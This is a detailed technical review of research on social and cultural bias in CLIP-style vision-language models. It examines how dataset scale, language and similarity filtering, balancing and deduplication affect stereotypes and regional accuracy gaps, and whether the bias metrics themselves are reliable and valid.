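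| GeoDE, best minus worst region (points) | 4.7 → 5.5 → 4.4 | 3.2 → 4.0 → 2.8 | 3.6 → 3.0 → 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that scaling up the data did not reduce association bias, and the average gap grew in all three models between 1 and 100 billion pairs. ViT-H gave "nurse" a probability of 0.38 for women and 0.04 for men with 1 billion pairs, and 0.65 and 0.16 with 100 billion.

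Part of the increase is an artefact of measuring in percentage points. The ViT-L model trained on 1 billion pairs chose "scientist" over "librarian" for nearly everyone, so any gap could only be small. Comparing odds instead of probabilities corrects for this, and the increase then almost disappears for ViT-B but remains for the two larger models. Five pairs of occupations and one run per model are also weak evidence of a trend.

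In one set of models, scaling greatly improved coverage of low-resource languages but left gender stereotypes as strong or stronger. A developer would have had to track both cultural diversity and gender associations to see that scaling made the models more inclusive in one respect but no better in the other.

A likely explanation is that these models learn to estimate how often words and images occur together in the data. A random sample of 1 billion pairs already contains a huge number of nurses, so the estimate of how often "nurse" occurs with images of women is fairly precise, and 99 billion more pairs from the same web will change it little. The same sample may contain only a handful of pairs showing a temple in a small town, or none, so more data improves that estimate considerably. On this account, scaling up adds what the sample lacks but doesn't correct skews in the web itself.

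Wang and colleagues write that scale narrows the accuracy gaps between groups. This holds for GeoDE, where the gap between regions was smaller in every model with 100 billion pairs than with 1 billion. The result for income is weaker, since the gap between rich and poor homes in Dollar Street narrowed by 3.5 points in ViT-B but hardly changed in ViT-H and widened slightly in ViT-L.

The accuracy gap between regions can narrow even when accuracy falls in all of them. When the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, ViT-B's accuracy on GeoDE fell in all six regions, and the gap shrank because accuracy fell more in Europe than in Africa. ViT-H's gap narrowed because its accuracy rose more on photographs from Africa (from 91.5% to 93.6%) than on those from Europe (from 95.2% to 96.3%).

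The experiment doesn't test for racial stereotypes or crime labels, so it can't show whether a larger dataset makes a model label more Black men "criminal". Because Google has not released the data, outsiders can't add such a test and repeat the experiment on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone could collect a similar dataset from public web pages.

### Filtering by language and by similarity

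Developers often keep only image-text pairs with English text. To measure the effect of this filtering, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: the English pairs alone, the pairs in all languages, and the pairs in all languages with the text machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion samples. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

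| Test (accuracy, %) | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| MS-COCO, right caption first | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks, naming the place | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE, guessing the country from ten examples | 16.4 | 26.3 | 26.2 |

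Models trained only on English data scored higher on ImageNet and MS-COCO but lower on every test of cultural diversity. In one example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. Someone who chose between the datasets by ImageNet and MS-COCO scores would therefore pick the one that works worse for most of the world.

Pouget and colleagues write that both global versions beat the English one by a significant margin, but this is clear only for the translated version. On Dollar Street, the untranslated data improved accuracy by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. The test labels are in English, which puts a model trained on many languages at a disadvantage.

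The filter lowered accuracy most for objects from poor households. In Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% in those above $1,998. Training on the translated data reduced the gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Increasing the data a hundredfold produced a smaller change in every one of Wang and colleagues' models, although the two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

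Training on global data first and English pairs last can keep some of the benefit of global data without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the translated global data for five sixths of the run and on English pairs for the rest. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, as good as with English alone, and it named 45.9% of landmarks correctly, compared with 43.8% for English alone. Training on translated data throughout gave 49.5% on landmarks, so switching to English lost most of the gain. The reverse order, English first and global data last, gave a worse trade-off.

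Filtering by similarity also changes what a model learns. Hong and colleagues had shown which groups a CLIP filter removes from the data, but they did not train models on the result. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L models on three datasets of 5 billion pairs each: random English pairs, English pairs that a CLIP model rated as good matches, and pairs selected by a classifier they had trained on unfiltered web data. After 30 billion samples, the results were:

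| Measure | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error (%) | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Dollar Street, error in naming the object (%) | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| Dollar Street, error in guessing the country (%) | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Landmarks, error in naming the place (%) | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Distance from an even split between "Male" and "Female" (points) | 31.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |

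The CLIP filter slightly improved ImageNet accuracy and halved the gender lean, but it worsened every cultural diversity score. The model trained on the data the classifier selected was the best at naming household objects and the worst at guessing which country they came from. The best dataset therefore differs between these two tests, which both use Dollar Street photographs, and an average over "cultural diversity" hides that difference.

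The gender score was unstable during training. With CLIP-filtered data, it was 26.6 points after 20 billion samples and 14.1 after 30 billion. It stayed below the score for random English pairs at all five training lengths, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable, but its size depends heavily on the training length.

### Balancing the data

If scale leaves stereotypes in place, changing the mix of pairs might remove them. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models to find out, with three runs of each setup. They distinguish two kinds of bias in a dataset. Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and a target share, such as half women and half men. Association bias concerns which words go with which group:

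$$\text{association bias} = \max_{k,r}\,\bigl|\Pr(y_r = 1\mid s_k = 1) - \Pr(y_r = 1\mid s_k = 0)\bigr|$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if a pair shows group $k$, and $y_r$ is 1 if it involves occupation $r$. If 0.4% of the pairs with women involve nurses and 0.1% of the other pairs do, the difference for that occupation is 0.3 percentage points. The bias of the dataset is the largest such difference. The bias of a model is the same measure with the model's own probabilities in place of the labels in the data.

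Their algorithm drops about 10% of the pairs so that women and men appear equally often and gender no longer correlates with occupation. A stricter version also removes correlations between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, a model might still link pilots to men because cockpits look like machines and pictures of machines tend to show men.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that, without balancing, training on more examples did not reduce representation bias, and longer training increased association bias. In the audits of released models, the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en also trained for longer than its counterpart, which may well have strengthened some of its stereotypes. However, their experiments tested gender and occupation, not race and crime.

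Balancing the training data reduced both kinds of bias, but in different ways. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used at the end of training, even if that was only the last 10%, so a developer can correct it with a short extra round of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, regardless of when it occurred. A stricter version of the balancing reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not meet all of its constraints at once.

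The largest test compared two SigLIP models trained on 10 billion samples of well-matched image-text pairs, one with balancing and one without. Each model saw a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had to pick which was, for example, the nurse. With balancing, the difference between how often the model picked each gender for the most skewed occupation on FairFace fell from 38.8 points to 29.9. The model without balancing picked the favoured gender 69% of the time, and the model with balancing 65%. The difference fell from 38.2 to 33.7 on UTKFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes.

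With balancing, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of MS-COCO images with a correct caption in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. In the smaller experiments, balancing had improved classification but worsened retrieval. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute this difference to the removal of pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in more than 40% of MS-COCO images. They conclude that balancing is useful but not enough on its own.

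Google has since used de-biased data for a public model family. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), representation bias in the ViT-L/16 model fell from 35.5 in the original SigLIP to 7.3. That is a far larger change than any increase in dataset size produced, but the comparison isn't controlled because other parts of the training also changed.

### Removing near-duplicates

In one of these experiments, *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) used public data. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that they could still download, and again on two half-size versions of the dataset. This is a scaling experiment in reverse, except that they removed near-duplicates instead of random pairs.

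The standard method, SemDeDup, clusters images by their CLIP vectors, finds groups of very similar images within each cluster, and keeps only the image in each group that is furthest from the cluster's centre. Slyman and colleagues suspected that this choice could change the mix of people in the dataset. Their method, FairDeDup, starts from 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each group of similar images, it finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the image that best matches that description.

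They tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled with 52 occupations and other roles, and measured how much more often a model recognised a role in one group than in another. They also had the models search FairFace for captions such as "a photo of a smart person" and calculated

$$\text{skew}_a = \ln\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the top 1,000 results}}{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the test set}}$$

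for each group. The highest value across groups is called MaxSkew, which is a different measure from the Max Skew that Al Sahili and colleagues use.

| Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right label in top five (%) | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| FACET, average gender gap (points) | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| FACET, largest gender gap (points) | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| FACET, average gap by skin tone (points) | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
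| FACET, largest gap by skin tone (points) | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| FACET, average gap between young and middle-aged (points) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| FairFace, MaxSkew by gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| FairFace, MaxSkew by race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |

Models trained on a deduplicated half of the data were almost as accurate as models trained on all of it, which is why developers like deduplication. But SemDeDup worsened every measure of gender bias, and its results for skin tone, race and age were mixed. FairDeDup reversed much of the increase in gender bias and produced less race skew than the full dataset, but it also produced a larger gap between young and middle-aged people.

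The changes are small. A gender skew of 0.153 means the over-represented gender appeared about 17% more often than its share of the test set, compared with 13% for the full data. Slyman and colleagues report one model per dataset, so some of the differences may be chance. They also trained every model for 16 passes over its data, so the models trained on halved data processed half as many samples. Training the halved-data models for 32 passes would show whether the missing pairs or the shorter training caused the changes. Other researchers could run that test because LAION-400M is public.

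## Whether accuracy predicts bias across many models

The audits of LAION models cover only three designs, and outsiders can't download Google's experimental models. But the OpenCLIP project alone offers nearly two hundred trained models, and researchers can run the same tests on all of them. Several groups have used such collections to check the common assumption that models with higher ImageNet scores are also fairer.

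More accurate models could plausibly be less biased, because a model that labelled every photograph correctly would do so for every group, so gaps in accuracy must eventually close. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested whether image classifiers are misled by spurious features, which often appear with an object but aren't part of it, and found that more accurate classifiers tended to be less vulnerable. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling real examples of a class from misleading ones. Neither result covers labels like "criminal", which have no correct answer for a portrait.

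### Worst-group accuracy in 194 models

The largest test so far is by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They took 194 models from OpenCLIP, trained on 24 datasets of between 13 million and 12.8 billion pairs, and compared each model's ImageNet accuracy with its worst-group accuracy on two other sets of pictures. For a model $f$, worst-group accuracy is

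$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where $D_g$ is the set of test pictures in group $g$, $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label. The fraction is the accuracy within one group, and the minimum picks the group with the lowest.

The first set, CelebA, has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. The images are divided into four groups by hair colour and gender. Classifiers are usually least accurate on blond men, who are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) counted 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. A classifier they trained on those images was 94.8% accurate overall but 41.1% accurate on its worst group, because it had partly learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour.

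UrbanCars has two misleading clues instead of one. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type (a compact, sports car or sedan) or a country type (a truck, jeep or pickup). Car type, background and object combine to make eight groups, and the hard ones are those where neither clue matches the car, such as a sedan beside a cow in a field. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a standard classifier trained on the UrbanCars training pictures, where clues and cars mostly match, gets 98.5% right on similar pictures but 20.0% in its worst group.

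Sarridis and colleagues gave the models text labels without such training, so any reliance on backgrounds or gender came from the web data. The table shows rank correlations across the 194 models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

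ImageNet accuracy predicts the CelebA result fairly well but the UrbanCars result poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6%, respectively. The first model did much worse on its worst group than random guessing between two labels, which would give about 50%.

Some of this spread is noise. Most of the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which implies about 125 pictures per group and a margin of error of nearly 9 points for a score around 50%. That much noise can't produce a difference of 55 points. Worst-group accuracy also falls if a model prefers one of the two labels, whatever the background.

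### Larger models

Parameter count had almost no correlation with the UrbanCars score. To isolate the effect of model size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differ only in the size of the image encoder. Within these sets, they made 26 comparisons of a smaller model with a larger one. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, and its score was 4.2 points lower on average.

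That average loss comes mainly from one group of models. In the nine of 26 comparisons that involve Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the larger model lost an average of 14.9 points, while in the other 17 it gained an average of 1.5. So these results don't establish that enlarging a model generally makes it worse at resisting misleading clues. The effect is erratic. With one dataset, the scores for four encoder sizes, from smallest to largest, were 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

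A breakdown of UrbanCars by group suggests why larger models gain so little. Accuracy correlated with model size at 0.52 on pictures where both clues match the car, but at only 0.16 where both clues mislead. Larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps with a truck on a farm but not with a truck on a city street. For data size, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.54.

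The exact figures depend on the wording of the labels. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 different sentence templates, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19. If the 194 models were independent, the higher figure would indicate a small but statistically significant benefit from model size. The correlation for data size also rose, from 0.41 to 0.49.

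### Larger and better-filtered datasets

The correlation with data size, which seems to favor scaling, depends heavily on a few tiny datasets. Models trained on 13 million pairs from CommonPool, the pool of web pairs used in DataComp, barely work, averaging 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars average rises to 40.7% at 128 million pairs and 62.0% at 1 billion. It then stops rising and is 60.8% at 12.8 billion, although ImageNet accuracy is 21 points higher than at 1 billion.

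Sarridis and colleagues list average scores for 19 datasets. If each dataset counts once, the rank correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars score is about 0.63. Without the three datasets of fewer than 200 million pairs, it drops to about 0.38, and with only 16 datasets left, that could easily be chance. Knowing that 13 million pairs is too few is therefore little help to a developer choosing between 400 million and 2 billion.

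Among datasets of roughly 2 billion pairs, the averages differ widely:

| Dataset | ImageNet (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DFN-2B | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B | 71.8 | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| Merged-2B | 78.6 | 78.7 | 57.0 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 77.4 | 84.2 | 49.7 |

DFNDR-2B is carefully filtered, while Sarridis and colleagues describe CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered. They attribute the 25-point difference between the two on UrbanCars "to curation alone", but the rest of the table doesn't fit that explanation well. MetaCLIP2-2.5B is also curated, and its models have the lowest UrbanCars average of the six. DFN-2B was built with a neural network that selects good image-text pairs, yet its average is within a point of LAION-2B's.

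Unlike DFN-2B, DFNDR-2B has extra training signals, including synthetic captions, on top of the filtering. Most of its models also belong to a single family, MobileCLIP2. The 25 points could come from the filtering, the extra signals, the family's design or some mixture. Curation probably matters, but this comparison can't show how much.

### Misleading clues and demeaning labels

Worst-group accuracy correlates positively with data size, yet in the audits ViT-L/14 labelled far more faces "criminal" after LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. These findings can both hold because the two kinds of study measure different things. UrbanCars contains no people, and the CelebA task is to identify a person's hair colour, which has a right answer. A model could identify the hair colour of every blond man correctly and still rank "criminal" above "human being" for all of them. More data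 might well teach a model what a sedan looks like in any setting while also teaching it which faces appear beside crime words.

For the two smaller designs in those audits, the results don't even appear to conflict. Their "criminal" rate fell with the larger dataset, and Sarridis and colleagues' averages for them on UrbanCars rose, from 52.0% with LAION-400M to 66.0% with LAION-2B-en for ViT-B/32 and from 66.4% to 67.2% for ViT-B/16. On CelebA, ViT-B/16 improved by nearly 4 points and ViT-B/32 lost about 2. Al Sahili and colleagues used crime labels and adjectives to reach their own conclusion about the importance of data, so it isn't a second confirmation of the UrbanCars result.

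### Pleasant and unpleasant associations

A third kind of bias test needs no correct answers. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, applied embedding association tests to 131 CLIP models. Such a test takes two groups of pictures or words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attributes, pleasant ones $A$ (such as "happy" or photographs of lakes) and unpleasant ones $B$ (such as "murderer" or photographs of explosions). It first calculates how much closer each item $w$ is to the pleasant set:

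$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then compares the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X\cup Y}$$

If $X$ has European American names and $Y$ has African American names, $d = 0.5$ means that the European American names are half a standard deviation closer to pleasantness. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on race, gender, age and two non-human comparisons (flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons). The average $d$ was 1.34 and 1.49 for the non-human comparisons, 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and about zero for age.

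They then fitted a regression to see which features of a model predict $d$. The family of datasets mattered, but neither dataset size nor parameter count had a significant effect. An earlier study of nine CLIP models by Berg and colleagues had linked larger datasets to less gender bias, but the regression, which used a larger sample of models, did not confirm this.

The baseline in the regression was Conceptual 12M, a set of 12 million pairs whose makers filtered out offensive content and replaced people's names with a generic person marker. Eight dataset families had significantly higher $d$ than this baseline. Most had coefficients between 0.31 and 0.40. The highest was 0.61, for the DFN datasets, which a neural network had filtered for quality. But in Sarridis and colleagues' tests, DFN-5B had the best CelebA average and nearly the best UrbanCars average, so the same style of filtering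 can score well or badly depending on the bias test.

Dataset family and size are hard to separate here. The two families with little measured bias, Conceptual 12M and a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, are both small, while the families with higher $d$ include nearly all the big web datasets. Because the regression has a separate coefficient for each family, it can detect an effect of size only from differences within families.

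A bigger problem is that the regression pools the tests on people with the non-human tests, which make up 8 of the 26. A model that associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than it does insects has learned something about how people use words, and this harms nobody. Some of the extra "bias" in models trained on filtered datasets may therefore just come from having learned meanings better.

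The same mixture affects the paper's claim that bias often rises with accuracy. Ghate and colleagues compared $d$ with scores on 35 classification and retrieval tasks. For flowers and instruments, the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.82. For people, the only significant positive correlation they report is 0.35, for race in tests that use images alone; most of the others for race and age were not significant. For gender, the correlation was −0.51 when the model compared pictures of people with words, and −0.27 for text alone. In these gender tests, more accurate models tended to associate men more closely with pleasant things. The average model associated pleasant things more with women, so some of that shift may have been towards neutrality.

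### Human-like judgements of faces

Dataset size did matter in a study of first impressions. People judge from a photograph whether a stranger is trustworthy or clever. They often agree with one another, though a face doesn't show either trait. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP models learn these judgements.

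They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes. For each face, they took its similarity to a sentence such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" and subtracted its similarity to the opposite, "a photo of someone who is shy". The rank correlation between these differences and the human ratings measures how closely the model's judgments of faces match people's.

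The models came mostly from Cherti and colleagues' scaling study. That gave Wolfe and colleagues 27 models covering every combination of three designs, three dataset sizes and three training lengths, a much better arrangement than a collection of unrelated public models. These are the average correlations with human ratings:

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million | 2.32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
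| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Models learned visible attributes such as happiness from the smallest dataset, but trustworthiness only from the largest. According to the abstract, the same is true of sexuality, but models trained on 80 million pairs already agreed with people about it to some extent, and the agreement grew with more data. Between 400 million and 2.32 billion pairs, agreement didn't change significantly for most attributes. Of the nine for which it did, two showed a decline.

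In a regression on all 34 attributes, dataset size significantly predicted human-like judgement, but model size and training length did not. The average effect of dataset size was modest, with an increase from 80 million to 2.32 billion image-text pairs raising the predicted correlation by about 0.08. Agreement among human raters had a much larger effect.

Models may learn subtle prejudices the way they learned scarce languages in Google's scaling experiments. Prejudices that people share only loosely appear faintly in captions, so a model may need billions of image-caption pairs to learn them. But the evidence is thin, because all nine models at each size trained on the same dataset.

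Whether a higher score is bad depends on the attribute. It reflects a skill when the model agrees with people about who looks happy, but a prejudice when the attribute is trustworthiness. Neither score measures a difference between racial groups.

### ImageNet progress and regional gaps

For everyday objects, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared ImageNet accuracy with accuracy by world region. They tested 98 models, many of them ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet itself, on Dollar Street and GeoDE. Their measure of inequality is the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

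$$\Delta = \max_{i,j}\,|P_i - P_j|$$

where $P_i$ is the accuracy in region $i$. On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the least accurate models to the most accurate. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. Some widening was inevitable, because a model that recognises hardly anything has no room for a large gap. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points, not much more than the 14.5-point average for ResNets, an older type of classifier.

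GeoDE showed no such trend. Its gaps were smaller (6.5 points for the best CLIP model), and accuracy improved at similar rates across regions. Richards and colleagues also found no improvement in the gaps from more training data or larger models. On average, the gaps were wider for larger training datasets and models, but the uncertainty was too great to establish a trend.

A small amount of suitable data had a clearer effect. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street photographs. The regional gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5 on Dollar Street and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE, even though the retraining included no GeoDE photographs.

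ImageNet accuracy is also weakly linked to performance on some tasks unrelated to fairness. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as classifying images from satellites and wildlife cameras. On several of these tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

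### Why public models can't settle the cause

Correlations like these are more useful for choosing a model to download than for working out what causes bias. If ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to results on UrbanCars, someone choosing a model should test separately for reliance on misleading clues, whatever the reason for the weak correlation.

The models are not independent. The 194 in Sarridis and colleagues' study share 24 datasets, and 85 belong to one family of designs. Thirty models trained on the same image-text pairs provide a lot of evidence about that dataset but almost none about dataset size in general. The usual significance tests treat them as thirty independent observations, which makes the p-values too small. Even models with different designs tend to share weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy on each class of object dropped when the usual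 misleading clues were weak or missing. Across 89 varied models, the patterns of these drops had an average correlation of 0.69 between models.

Design choices also change together over time. A model from 2025 is likely to have more training data, better filtering, sharper images and a different loss function than one from 2021, so a correlation between bias and any one of these partly reflects the others. Matched comparisons, like those Sarridis and colleagues made for encoder size, reduce this problem but leave few cases. Developers also mostly release models that did well on ImageNet, so the collection has few models trained on datasets built with other aims.

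Controlled training experiments can separate these causes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) used them to study why CLIP copes unusually well with new kinds of image, such as sketches. Public models alone couldn't show whether the cause was the size of the dataset, the use of captions, the contrastive loss or the choice of training images. The experiments varied these factors and ruled out the first three as the main cause, leaving the choice of images. No comparable experiments exist for crime labels on faces.

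## Whether the harm metrics themselves can be trusted

Nobody can directly observe how prejudiced a model is. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call a property like this a construct, an abstraction that researchers must infer from things they can observe. Researchers often infer socioeconomic status, for example, from income. COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, treats reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the score partly reflects whom the police arrest. In the face audits of CLIP, researchers infer racial stereotyping from which of eight phrases the model matches most closely to a portrait.

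A measure is unreliable if repeating it gives different results. It lacks construct validity if it measures something other than what it is meant to measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains that the two problems need different fixes. An invalid test may still work well for another kind of bias, while an unreliable test may be based on a sound idea and need only better execution.

Harm metrics automatically pass the simplest reliability test, which is to repeat the measurement, because a fixed model gives the same scores for the same photographs and sentences. A harder test is to make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "a photo of" with "a picture of", and check whether the result stays the same.

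To assess whether a measurement is valid, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate the broad concept from its explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting numbers. In their example, researchers might define text that demeans social groups by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and then have people count the patterns. If a colleague objects that the patterns leave out common slurs, the problem is in the definition, and more careful counting won't fix it. They add that a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to recheck validity in each new context.

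### Labels and wording

Adding one label to a test can change which group a model seems to treat worse, as happened in OpenAI's check of CLIP. When Agarwal and colleagues added "child" to the labels CLIP could choose from, the share of people aged 10 to 19 who got a crime-related or animal label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their fifties, it hardly moved, from 19.1% to 18.6%.

The choice of labels can also affect which race a model seems to harm most. The labels in OpenAI's check included combinations of race and gender, and CLIP gave crime-related labels to 24.9% of White faces and 16.4% of Black faces. In the audits by Birhane and colleagues, where the only inoffensive label was "human being", OpenCLIP models labelled Black men "criminal" more often than White men. The audits also used different models and photographs from OpenAI's check, so the labels may not explain the whole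 reversal.

A third choice is the minimum probability a label needs to count. The "nanny" and "mobster" labels that Agarwal and colleagues found for members of Congress appeared with a cut-off of 0.5%. With a cut-off of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator".

Birhane and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse their results, but reply that they made the most standard ones available. They copied the sentence and the procedure from OpenCLIP's example code, used tightly controlled portraits, and still found it hard to avoid a harmful effect.

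This is a good answer to the suspicion that they were searching for a bad result, but it does less to show that the result is reliable, because other standard choices might have given a different one. In two of the three designs they compared, "criminal" labels instead became less common as the dataset grew.

Sensitivity to the wording of the sentence template is fairly easy to deal with. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) found that changing the template caused large swings in accuracy, even after further training on a few examples. To reduce this sensitivity, developers usually calculate ImageNet accuracy from an average over 80 templates, and a harm test could do the same.

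Averaging over lists of labels makes less sense, since each list represents a different use of the model. A shop that sorts camera footage into "customer" and "thief" has a different problem from a photo library with a thousand ordinary tags. An auditor can report results for several lists, but no single list is correct.

### Forced choice among insults

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned an insult to 87% of the Chicago portraits when seven of the eight available labels were insults. In OpenAI's own check, a model of the same design had the same seven insults plus 14 labels for race and gender, and it assigned an insult to about a fifth of the FairFace photographs. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, but much of it probably arises because the first test had only one label that wasn't an insult.

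A rate of 87% therefore doesn't mean that the model would insult most people in normal use. But the forced choice is still useful because real users can write any list, including a bad one, and the test shows what the model does with it. It also shows differences between groups that wouldn't appear if the model chose "man" or "woman" every time.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by comparing two labels at a time. For one picture, with cosine similarities $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the two labels and the usual scaling factor of 100, the softmax function gives

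$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{100\,(c_1-c_2)}$$

The ratio of "criminal" to "human being" for a given face is the same with eight labels or eight hundred, because the other labels cancel out, but it still depends on how those two labels are worded.

### Ratios of rare events

Al Sahili and colleagues measure inequality between groups with Max Skew, which divides the gap between two groups' rates by the lower rate. When the rates are low, a handful of photographs can change the score greatly. The table assumes 800 photographs per group, close to the number for each combination of race and gender in their FairFace test.

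| Rates in the two groups | Photographs labelled | Gap (points) | Max Skew | If two fewer in the lower group | If two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1.5% | 4 and 12 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% and 30% | 160 and 240 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The second pair has ten times the gap but only a quarter of the skew. When the expected count is four, chance alone commonly raises or lowers the observed count by two, which is enough to move the skew anywhere between 1 and 5.

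Chance also raises Max Skew, because the measure can't go below zero. If a model treats two groups identically and would label four people in each on average, it may well label three in one and five in the other, which gives a skew of 0.67. So an unbiased model would usually get a positive score.

The skew between two groups is not meaningful if one group's rate is zero. ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M labelled none of the Asian men in the Chicago portraits "criminal", so the skew between Black and Asian men was infinite. When trained on LAION-2B-en, the model gave that label to far more men of both groups, but the skew was only 1.7.

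Ratios capture something people care about. If guards stop one group three times as often as another, the first group has a grievance even if stops are rare. Ratios also become less noisy with more photographs. For a rate of 0.5%, an auditor needs about 20,000 photographs per group to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. FairFace has 108,501 photographs, or about 15,500 per racial group, so using all of them instead of a tenth would come fairly close to that number.

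Researchers can't use more photographs to decide whether a ratio, a gap in percentage points or the overall harm rate matters most. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really about values, and that people should debate those values openly instead of hiding them in mathematics.

### What else is in the picture

*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to search engines, sums up one check on validity as "What else is the measurement capturing?" With everyday photographs, the measurement often also captures the background. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examines four sets of photographs that researchers use to test for gender bias. A simple classifier trained to predict a person's gender from only a list of the objects in the picture was right 71% to 81% of the time, compared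 with 50% for random guessing. With the person blacked out, a second classifier was right 58% to 66% of the time from the background.

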